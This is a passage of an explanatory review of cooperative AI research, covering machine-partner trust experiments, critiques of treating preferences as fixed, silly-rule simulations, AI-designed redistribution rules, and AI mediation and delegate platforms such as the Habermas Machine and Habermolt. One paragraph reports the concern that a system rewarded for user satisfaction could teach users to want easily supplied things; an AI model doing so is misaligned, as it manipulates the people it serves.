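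An economist would first ask who received the machine's money and how the machine responded when people defected. People who defect against a bot that always cooperates may only be showing that they understand the game. Before accepting that people cooperate less with machines, she would want truthful instructions, stakes large enough to matter to participants, and a named person who benefits whether the partner is a human or a machine. She would also want the difference to persist over many rounds, because people may start with a wrong idea of how machines play and correct it as they gain experience.

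Even with these safeguards, an experiment could show that people treat machines differently without showing why, and a psychologist would want to know why. People might be less generous to a machine because they believe it has no feelings, because they think others would exploit it too, or both. She would want experiments that change one of these beliefs at a time, and that measure beliefs before participants make a selfish choice they might want to justify. She would also want results from several countries, since American participants exploited an AI's trust much more than Japanese participants did. She would be more willing than the economist to mislead people about their partner if this was the only way to isolate the effect of the label.

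Computer scientists would ask which machine the experiment used. The bot in the 2019 experiment couldn't talk, while the fair language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tested received about as much cooperation as people did. An engineer would want results for new groups of participants and for many different agents, including some designed by teams that hadn't seen the experiment. She would treat a ten-point penalty more as a measure of the agent's performance, which a better agent might improve, than as a fact about people.

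A complex systems scientist would add that an average over 50 rounds doesn't show where behaviour is heading. In the collapsing world that Barfuss and colleagues studied, a small initial drop in cooperation made no lasting difference if the agents were patient enough, but it could lead to permanent defection if they were only moderately patient.

Political scientists would object that the participants were mostly strangers who had no say in the rules and never met again. Makovi and colleagues found no clear reduction in cooperation with machines when groups could both reward and punish, so the claim that people cooperate less with machines is incomplete unless it specifies the rules. Political scientists would want to compare workplaces, markets or public offices with different rules for dealing with machines, and to know whether people behave differently when they helped choose those rules.

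That kind of evidence can leave the cause unclear. If people cooperate more with machines on platforms that have a good complaints procedure, the procedure may be the cause, or careful companies may offer both good procedures and better machines. Yasseri and colleagues recommend experiments for identifying causes, and field studies and digital records for observing behaviour in natural settings. They also want researchers to follow people for longer. In one experiment they describe, pairs of people repeatedly drove robotic vehicles by remote control with automated help. The researchers kept watching after switching the help off, and found effects on how people reciprocated that the immediate task results would not have revealed.

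A platform could meet several of these demands at once with a field experiment. It could truthfully tell a random half of its users that their partner is a machine, and the other half that their partner may be a machine or a person. It could also say who receives the money, use several different agents, and introduce a complaints procedure in some randomly chosen markets. Comparing only the users who were paired with machines would then show the label's effect under each set of rules. To answer the political scientist's last question, the platform would also need to let some users vote on the procedure themselves.

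## Should people's preferences be taken as given?

Most research on cooperation judges arrangements by what people want, much as a platform does when it lets its users vote on a complaints procedure. Dafoe and colleagues write that cooperative AI "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given". Researchers can try to find out what people want and help them get it, but they don't ask whether people ought to want something else.

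Taking preferences as given provides the field with a precise problem. Dafoe and colleagues feared that "Cooperative AI" would otherwise become a vague label for anything trustworthy or beneficial. Researchers can look for changes that benefit some agents, by their own standards, and harm none. All parties can accept this test even if they agree on little else. Suppose a choir and a metal band rent the same hall on different evenings, and each would rather have the other's evening. They can swap without agreeing about music, and nobody has to judge whose music deserves the hall.

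The test also takes the starting point as given. If the band got both of the best evenings by bullying the caretaker, a fairer division would still fail the test, because the band would lose an evening. Dafoe and colleagues mention a weaker standard, Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, which allows a change if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. But the winners don't have to pay, so the losers may have no reason to agree.

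Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to express their preferences fully, may not be conscious of them, and may misrepresent them to get a better deal. These problems make preferences hard to discover. Critics of taking preferences as given go further, arguing that people often have no settled preference to discover, or have one that reflects how little they have been able to get.

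### Different questions, different answers

Psychologists have found many ways in which wording and circumstances change what people say they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses such findings to argue that people construct preferences as needed from their reasons and values. One finding is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Suppose a nurse who has Sundays off turns down £40 to work one. If Sunday work were already part of her job, she might also refuse to pay £40 to have a Sunday off. Neither change would then pass the test of mutual improvement, so whichever arrangement came first would stay in place.

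The wording of a question can affect how people judge a picture. In *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI2050 research programme, Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers asked some people whether an outfit had short sleeves and others whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was generally less likely to say yes. An AI system trained only on the first group's factual answers would therefore enforce the dress code more strictly than people would.

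Sometimes people can't rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. If she were merely indifferent, a slightly higher income in one country would make her prefer it, but if she finds the two incomparable, it may not. A utility function, which assigns a number to every option, can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

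A defender of the assumption can reply that AI systems should satisfy the preferences people would have with more time and information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this, and suggest that a system should interpret many apparent errors as sensible shortcuts by people with limited time and give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. This would help someone who misread a question, but not someone who still can't rank the two countries after years of thought.

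### Learning to want less

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A nurse who has never had a free weekend may stop wanting one. If an AI system gives her every weekend shift, she doesn't complain, her colleagues get the weekends off they want, and the schedule satisfies everyone's stated preferences. More information may not change her mind, since she already knows that other people have weekends off.

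Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an AI system can also change people's preferences. A system rewarded for satisfying its users could earn that reward by teaching them to want things that are easy to provide. To prevent this, designers would have to distinguish acceptable influences on people's preferences from unacceptable ones, and there is no agreed way to do that.

However, some people do like working weekends. An outsider who overrules them may be wrong, and is disrespectful even if she is right. A more cautious response is to offer the nurse some weekends off and see whether she still volunteers to work them. Sen and Nussbaum's argument is a good reason not to treat contentment as proof of fairness, but it does not justify letting an engineer decide what people should want.

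### Hadfield's account of cooperation

The criticisms so far concern one person's preferences. Hadfield, in *The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation*, a keynote at the first Cooperative AI workshop, argued that preferences, incentives to coordinate, and two-sided commitments can't by themselves explain human cooperation. In her 2025 talk, Hadfield sets out her alternative as a story about human evolution:

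1. People gain by specialising. One collects water and another collects berries, and both get better with practice. But each will specialise only if she is confident of getting a share of what the other brings back.
2. The group therefore needs shared judgements about what is acceptable. In hunter-gatherer groups, for example, everyone should help, and everyone who is in the camp when there is food gets to eat.
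3. Bystanders enforce these judgements. Someone who never helps may face criticism or expulsion from the whole group.
4. Bystanders have to expect others to condemn the same behaviour, so they need a common source for their judgements. This may once have been discussion around a fire, and later a council of elders or a court.
5. Groups did better, and their institutions spread, when their rules were stable enough to rely on but could adapt to new conditions.

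The water collector and the berry picker could also keep each other honest by threatening to stop trading. That threat wouldn't protect a traveller whom the berry picker will never meet again, or someone too ill to have anything to trade, but bystanders can protect both.

In the AI2050 interview, Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. She and her colleagues asked people whether they would help enforce a decision, such as an order that a thief pay three goats for the one he stole. People were willing if the elders had announced their meeting in all the villages, as the rules require, but not if the elders had skipped this step. Hadfield was still analysing the data, but the answers suggest that people's support for a decision depends on how it was reached, not only on whether they like the result.

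Hadfield describes values as an equilibrium, a pattern that people maintain by responding to one another. If she is right, developers can't find a group's values by adding up individual preferences. She wants AI agents to be able to join an unfamiliar group and work out its rules, mainly by watching what people punish and whose judgement they consult.

### Why pointless rules might help

Many rules have no obvious benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes how Awá men in Brazil make their arrows. They use only dark feathers, keep the arrows warm in smoke, and carry far more than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the village.

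Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *silly* if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They argue that silly rules show whether a group enforces its rules in general. A newcomer who sees villagers mock someone for wearing bright feathers learns, without risk to herself, that they probably also act against thieves.

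Their simulation has groups of 100 members, some of whom always punish violations while the rest never do. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, she neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by showing that they will punish. Members can leave for good and get 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers.

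Members don't know how many punishers there are, so each keeps a running tally. With a tally of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, a member expects 60% of bystanders to punish, and meeting another non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. If a shock to her confidence shrinks the tally to 1.2 and 0.8, she still expects 60%, but meeting one non-punisher lowers her estimate to 40%, and she may leave a group that is doing well. Silly rules give her more observations. If they govern 90% of interactions, she observes nine harmless interactions for every one that could hurt her.

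Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings.

| Members' belief about punishers | True share of punishers | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, confident | 60% | More members leave and more groups collapse |
| 60%, uncertain | 60% | If the rules are cheap, about 75% of groups survive, with 50 members on average |
| 60%, uncertain | 40% | If the rules are cheap, groups collapse much faster |

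In the first case, silly rules are only a burden, since members already know what they need to know. In the second case, groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. The third result is also a benefit, because members are better off leaving a group that no longer protects them.

These results depend on the assumption that anyone who enforces one rule enforces them all. In practice, a manager may be strict about ties and relaxed about bullying, so her enforcement of the dress code would give false reassurance. A dress code that is easy to enforce can also make some people miserable, but the model leaves out the burden of obeying silly rules because the people who obey or break them are not members of the group.

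People may also enforce pointless rules for a simpler reason. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that people generally feel good when they see familiar behaviour and bad when it is unfamiliar, and treat others accordingly. If so, the Awá villagers might mock bright feathers just because they look odd, and we could infer little from this about how the villagers treat thieves.

A second simulation suggests that silly rules can also help agents learn to enforce rules. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had eight agents at a time gather berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point for each further berry. This delay made the cause hard to identify, and agents without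 any rule never learned to avoid the poison.

In other groups, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others. When an agent punished a marked agent, the target lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. When it punished an innocent one, the target lost 35 and the punisher lost 20. Some groups also had a silly rule against eating a harmless berry. Their agents had more practice at punishing, and avoided the poisonous berry better throughout training. Some groups without the silly rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but groups with it did not. Total rewards were higher with the silly rule only in the middle of training, partly because enforcing a pointless rule itself reduces the total.

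The agents didn't invent these rules, and the 15-point reward removed the usual temptation to leave punishment to others. The simulation therefore can't explain why bystanders would enforce rules without such a reward.

Both simulations give their agents fixed payoffs, so neither refutes the assumption that preferences are given. They show that researchers can model third-party punishment without dropping that assumption. Hadfield's more serious challenge is that living under rules changes what people want. If it does, a designer can't first record everyone's preferences and then choose rules to satisfy them, because the new rules may change those preferences.

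### Standards for a role

Many alignment researchers still use preferences to represent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards that are suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

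They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, which may differ from what they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, so a majority of raters can be wrong about whether a reply meets it. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, counting every rating equally will produce a system that repeats them. Developers might do better to give more weight to ratings from the people such replies harm, who often know more about the damage.

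Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI assistant should be modeled on a good human assistant. She admits when she doesn't know what her employer wants. When he faces a hard choice, she helps him understand it without pretending to know the answer. She considers his lasting values as well as his latest request, and she refuses to harm others for him. An AI tutor or content moderator would need different standards.

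The best-known argument for adding up preferences instead is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the AI system and all the people it serves have preferences that a utility function can represent, and share the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

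U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real people's preferences are incomplete, and that comparing one person's utility with another's requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics. The theorem also doesn't set the weights, so someone still has to decide how much each person counts.

Role-based standards have a similar problem, because someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. People also bring their existing preferences to the negotiation. A nurse who has learned to expect little may ask for little, and an employer who can replace her has the stronger position. A written standard is at least easier to challenge than preferences hidden in training data, but negotiation alone doesn't solve the problem Sen and Nussbaum identified.

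Prevailing norms can also be unjust or out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that systems that learn norms from children's stories may preserve ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. Hadfield's account explains how groups maintain rules, whatever their content. An agent could learn as much about enforcement from a rule that bars women from a trade as from a rule about feathers, and an agent that only predicts punishment would learn to follow both.

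Hadfield wants AI agents to adapt as norms change, but norms often change because some people break them and bystanders decline to object. If millions of AI agents waited for others to change first, bad norms might last longer. Agents that ignored norms could also do damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that disregard silly rules would make human drivers less sure that anyone enforces the important ones.

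### Who works the night shifts?

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to divide 12 night shifts a month among four nurses, with at most six each. The assistant has a survey of how much each nurse dislikes nights, a record of how often each agreed to cover extra ones, and the clinic's custom that the two newest nurses do all the nights.

| Nurse | Dislike of nights (0–10) | Extra nights accepted | Year joined | Shifts by survey | Shifts by past choices | Shifts by custom |
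|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 3 | 8 of 10 | 2021 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tom | 9 | 5 of 10 | 2009 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ines | 8 | 2 of 10 | 2020 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Paul | 5 | 4 of 10 | 2012 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant follows the survey, it minimises total dislike by giving the nights to Maya and Paul. This rewards anyone who exaggerates, as Tom may have done. It also treats Maya's 3 and Tom's 9 as measurements on the same scale, although Maya may be less used to complaining.

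Past choices are harder to fake. A common way to learn from them is to assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Maya accepted extra nights four times as often as she refused them, so β times the difference in value between accepting and refusing is ln 4, or about 1.4. The assistant concludes that she likes extra nights. But the same record would fit someone who hates them and reliably chooses what she likes least. That is far-fetched, but it shows that choices reveal preferences only if we already know something about how people choose. More likely, Maya accepted because her contract is due for renewal and she is afraid to refuse. Ines may have refused because she had no childcare.

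The assistant could instead learn the custom by noticing that colleagues grumble when a senior nurse gets a night shift. Giving the nights to newcomers was reasonable when each one soon passed them on to the next. But the clinic hasn't hired anyone since 2021, so Maya and Ines are still doing them. The grumbling is evidence that colleagues still expect the custom to be followed, but it doesn't show whether the custom is still fair.

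All three methods give Maya six nights, but her insecure position could explain her mild answer, her willingness to accept and her colleagues' expectations. The methods' agreement may therefore not be strong evidence that she should have six nights.

Under the test of mutual improvement, with the present custom as the starting point, Ines could give Paul some nights in exchange for his Christmas shift. The clinic could not give everyone three nights, because Tom and Paul would be worse off.

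A standard for the role could require the assistant to ask about childcare and health, to ignore shifts that nurses accepted while their contracts were up for renewal, and to show everyone how many nights each nurse has worked. It could also require the assistant to tell the nurses and their manager that seniority and equal shares conflict, and to let them choose between the two. Maya would still need a safe way to object, since the manager who renews her contract may also write the standard.

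## Can AI systems help people agree on shared rules?

Four nurses can agree on a rota by talking, but thousands of hospital staff can't, and a manager who writes the rules alone may choose ones that most staff dislike. An AI system could help by searching for rules that people would vote for, or by drafting a text that a divided group can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried both, and others have more recently let AI agents deliberate in people's place.

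### Designing a rule to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) adapted the public goods game, keeping its usual multiplier of 1.6. They gave one of the four players 10 coins per round and the other three 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. A redistribution rule then determined how much of the pot each player got back.

They first compared rules based on three familiar views of justice. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the pot equally. The *libertarian* rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so nobody loses out for starting with less. If the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the other three each contribute all 4 of theirs, the pot grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

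| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poorer player | Rich player's total, with the 5 she kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player would have earned more by keeping her 10 coins and contributing nothing. In an experiment with 756 people, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but rich players' contributions stayed flat. Contributions fell over time under strict equality, as they usually do in this game, and rose under the libertarian rule, which leaves the initial inequality in place.

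Koster and colleagues wanted an AI system to find a rule that players would prefer to any of these. Training it with real people would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. In pilot games, people's votes depended most on their payout relative to their endowment, so the researchers made each simulated player more likely to vote for the rule that gave her the higher payout relative to her endowment. A coin paid to someone with an endowment of 2 therefore counts five times as much as a coin paid to someone with 10, so the system can win more votes by favouring poorer players.

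The rule was another neural network. In each round, it received the four players' endowments and contributions and calculated each player's share of the pot. Over 10,000 training steps, an algorithm adjusted the network to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-made rules in a simulated tournament. The researchers then tested the network on new people, used those people's choices to improve the simulation, and retrained it.

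The game and mechanism design came from economics, and the search for a rule came from computer science. The competing rules came from political philosophy, and the idea of voting between them came from democratic politics. The simulated players depended on the kind of evidence psychologists collect about what people actually do with their coins.

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a hand-made alternative, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. Two more experiments, with 736 and 244 players, used the alternatives in the last two rows of the table.

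| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained with purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The winning rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. Its narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. In Koster and colleagues' supplementary results, the winning rule got 64.5% of votes when all four players had 10 coins, but only 43.5% when the poorer players had 2.

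The rival rule, trained with self-interested players, shows why the human data mattered. When endowments were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who should have been able to outvote the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, so the pot shrank and the poorer players lost out too. When endowments were equal, the two AI rules were about equally popular.

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They gave too little to poorer players who contributed a large share of what they had. Players didn't know which referee was the AI. Koster and colleagues accept that people might have preferred a human if they had known, which seems quite possible given the machine penalty.

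### What if the majority votes to exploit someone?

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes may favour a majority at a minority's expense. For example, if four players have equal endowments, a rule that divides the whole pot among the first three would probably win three of the four votes. Their network couldn't learn this rule because they had built it to treat every player position alike, but it could still treat people differently according to their endowments.

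In the game, the rich player could protect herself by not contributing, so the rule that neglected her did badly. A minority with nothing that the majority needs can't protect itself this way. If someone were too ill to contribute half of her coins, the AI's rule would pay her almost nothing, and the other players could vote for that rule without losing anything.

The experiment also gave outvoted players more influence than a majority vote would. A lottery chose the rule for the final rounds, and each rule's chance of winning equalled its share of the group's votes, so a player who was alone in her preference had a one-in-four chance of getting her way.

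Koster and colleagues reply that the danger is less serious for the question they studied, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in their game, as they do in real income distributions. For other questions, they suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's training objective, much as the law often limits what a majority may do. They also say they are proposing a way to discover policies rather than an "AI government", and that people would decide whether to adopt a policy. These safeguards are reasonable, but the designers would have to decide before training begins which minorities to protect.

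The votes are also weak evidence that players found the AI's rule fair. After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, including which was fairer and which would be better for them personally. Koster and colleagues found that the answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor of how they had voted.

### Sharing a pool that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round whatever they did before. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a resource that people can use up, like the fish in the lake. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an allocation rule distributes units among four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%. If the rule hands out all 200, players must return about 143 to refill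 the pool, so each could keep about 14 every round until the game ends.

The researchers again trained a network with simulated players, this time to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. They then tested it with 160 groups of four people, using 40 groups for each of four rules. Each group played 40 rounds.

Equal shares encouraged free riding, and only 5% of groups reached the last round with all four players still receiving units. Another rule gave players shares in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round. It kept the pool going in 60% of groups, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so she had nothing to return and could not rejoin. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players in the game in 30% of groups.

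The AI's rule sustained the pool in 65% of groups, and in more than half of those groups all four players were still taking part. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule and were spread more equally among players. The AI typically cut off a free rider for one to five rounds, then made her a more generous offer to bring her back. It also shared more equally when the pool was full and was harsher when the pool was low.

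Koster and colleagues used these observations to write a simpler rule:

player's allocation = w × equal share + (1 − w) × proportional share, where w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units w is about 0.32, at 180 it is about 0.10, and at 100 it is close to zero. Therefore, the players who return the most rebuild the pool, and the others rejoin once there is enough to give them a useful amount.

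In a second experiment, this rule earned players about as much as the AI's did, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the AI on the additional data, and in a third experiment its new rule earned players more than the simple rule. Players still clearly preferred the simple rule and rated it as fairer and easier to understand, so a designer who looked only at total earnings would have chosen the less popular rule. Players may have liked the simple rule itself, or they may have liked knowing how it worked, because the researchers had explained their hand-made rules to them.

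Players in these experiments couldn't talk, vote or set up their own sanctions. Koster and colleagues chose this setting to learn what a planner could do when a group can't organise itself. The results therefore don't show that an AI planner would do better than the communities Ostrom studied. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the same problem in networks, where each person exchanges resources only with neighbours, and examines whether people can turn the AI's policy into simpler rules.

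### Drafting a statement for a divided group

A group often has to work out what it wants before it can vote on a rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of donor kidneys in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates debated how to allocate them and produced a widely praised formula that weighs ten variables, but this took 20 years. More generally, the political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard for a society to include as many people as possible, count them equally and have them think issues through, all at the same time. A referendum includes everyone but doesn't require discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses an issue thoroughly but includes only a few people.

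In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine, an attempt to make discussion faster and easier to scale. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through communication.

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
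3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the most promising drafts.
5. Members rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements. Members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

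The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs. Suppose three people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. To break this cycle, the method gives more weight to the larger victories, so A wins. Arrow's theorem still applies, since C would win if B were not on the list.

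An earlier version of the system scored each statement by adding up how much each person was predicted to like it, or by using only the lowest prediction. The later version uses rankings, which need no common scale and give people less reason to exaggerate. When the designers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

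The language models come from computer science and the aim of reaching common ground through discussion from political theory. The voting rule comes from social choice theory, which economists and political scientists share. Psychology contributed the experiment, which compared the machine with human mediators and measured people's views before and after.

The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This lead is modest, and the designers think that speed and scale matter more than beating human mediators. The AI took seconds, while people took minutes. Tessler and colleagues add that groups were less divided after the discussion, and that the main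 findings held in a demographically representative UK sample.

The experiments also provide some evidence that the majority doesn't simply dictate the wording of the statements. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the statements revised after the round of criticism gave minority views more weight than that. But this extra weight doesn't protect a minority from what the majority does afterwards.

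### Agreeing on a text

People can endorse the same statement and still disagree about what to do. A group divided over the voting age might agree that young people deserve a greater say in politics, while each side thinks this supports its own position. A system that searches for broad approval may favor such statements. The 56% therefore shows that people liked the text, but not that they would accept the same law.

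Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the machine and argues that the machine's training data, goal and way of combining opinions all reflect choices about what deliberation is for.

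Tessler and colleagues reply that designers should openly build principles of fairness into the system and keep checking that it follows them. They see the voting rule as an advantage because anyone can inspect it and a community could change it, for example to give minorities more influence. This is a good answer to the charge that the choices are hidden, but it is less helpful against Volpe, whose objection would apply to any voting rule that selects a single statement for everyone.

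*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine also doesn't give participants any information about the issue. A group that shares a factual mistake could therefore reach agreement on it. The designers leave gathering opinions and managing live discussion to people or other systems. A citizens' assembly could hear from experts first and use the machine only to draft its conclusions.

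*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join an AI-assisted deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't see what an AI mediator produces during the study, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, a statement that every participant endorses may not represent the people who didn't take part.

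### Sending an agent instead

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. Habermolt, a public website, tries to spare its users this work by having AI agents deliberate for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and its early results. Its co-authors include Bakker, who helped design the Habermas Machine.

On Habermolt, a user's agent interviews her and stores what it learns in a written memory. At intervals she chooses, it looks for open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her views. It writes an opinion for her, can propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from the agents' rankings. The user can later change anything her agent wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result. Habermolt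 takes its account of representation from political science and its agents from computer science. Psychologists have found that the wording of a question can change people's answers, which could affect Habermolt's interviews.

By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Low and colleagues first examined whether the agents expressed distinct views by measuring how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. The agents may have been expressing the language model's usual view instead of their users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and more varied opinions don't necessarily represent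 users more accurately.

Low and colleagues also tested whether statements that represent a group well are specific enough to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents compared with a baseline statement, which a single model had written without special instructions. The two models also rated how specific each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

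| Method | Judge | Preferred to the comparison statement | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| One model, told to be specific | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade specificity against representativeness, because a statement that names a deadline or a responsible person will lose some supporters. Of the models used as judges, GPT-5.4 mini rated specific statements as far less representative, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as only slightly less so. Asking the users themselves would be a better test. The researchers suggest that a platform could also rewrite the winning statement to be more specific, though users would then need a chance to reject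 the new version.

Letting users correct their agents is meant to keep the agents faithful to them, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a post from July 2026, that people also don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. Low and Duys tried emailing each user about the position that user was most likely to disagree with. When a user does correct her agent's memory, the correction affects only future deliberations, and she has to find and fix earlier mistakes herself.

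### What people lose by staying away

People often change their minds when they have to explain themselves to someone who disagrees. They also learn to argue and compromise. If the nurses sent agents to discuss the rota, Tom might never learn why Ines can't work nights, even if he read the final statement. In a report on a retreat in October 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly warned against reducing public deliberation to collecting fixed preferences.

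Low and Duys accept that sending AI agents to represent people could let civic skills decay, and that predicting what someone wants is different from having permission to act for them. They reply that their agents are meant for decisions where bringing people together costs too much, so most of those affected currently have no say. They don't want the agents to replace people who already take part.

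This reply is strong when people would otherwise have no say at all, but weaker if cheap agents give organisers a reason to stop holding meetings. A landlord could consult 200 tenants' agents in an afternoon and claim broad support for a rent increase, even if the agents' answers came mostly from the model they run on rather than from the tenants' views. The tenants might not find out that their agents had misrepresented them. Someone could also skew the result by sending in several agents or giving one an extreme position, and Low and Duys acknowledge that their voting method doesn't prevent this.

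The Cooperative AI Foundation's report recommends starting with low-stakes decisions and moving to more important ones as the tools improve and gain support. A tenants' association could begin with the rules for a shared garden. It could ask the agents for a proposal, keep the proposal hidden until after its usual meeting, and then compare it with what the tenants decided. If the tenants changed their minds during the meeting, the association would also learn what the agents had missed.

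## Can a technical solution by itself make cooperation just?

A tenants' association can use AI to write garden rules that every member follows and still treat subtenants unfairly by leaving them out. Garrett Hardin doubted that technology alone could solve the problems of sharing a limited world. In the subtitle of his 1968 article, he wrote that the population problem "has no technical solution" and called for a change in morality.

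People who are more hopeful about technology may mean that it can get people to cooperate more, that it can divide the gains fairly, or that it can give everyone affected a reason to accept the result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a group can cooperate well and still divide the gains unfairly, and a fair division may come from a process in which the people affected had no say.

### Can machines make people cooperate?

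*Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), a Michigan State University press notice, reported that AI agents in a public goods game "override natural human greed". The underlying study, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024), used 1,024 simulated players, each with a fixed probability of contributing to a common pot, and had no human participants.

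In each generation, every player played five games in a group with four partners, some of whom Hintze and Adami replaced with AI agents. A contribution cost 1, and the researchers varied the multiplier, r. Players who scored higher left more copies of themselves in the next generation, and occasional mutations gave a player a new random probability. The researchers ran the simulation for 10,000 generations, 100 times for each setting.

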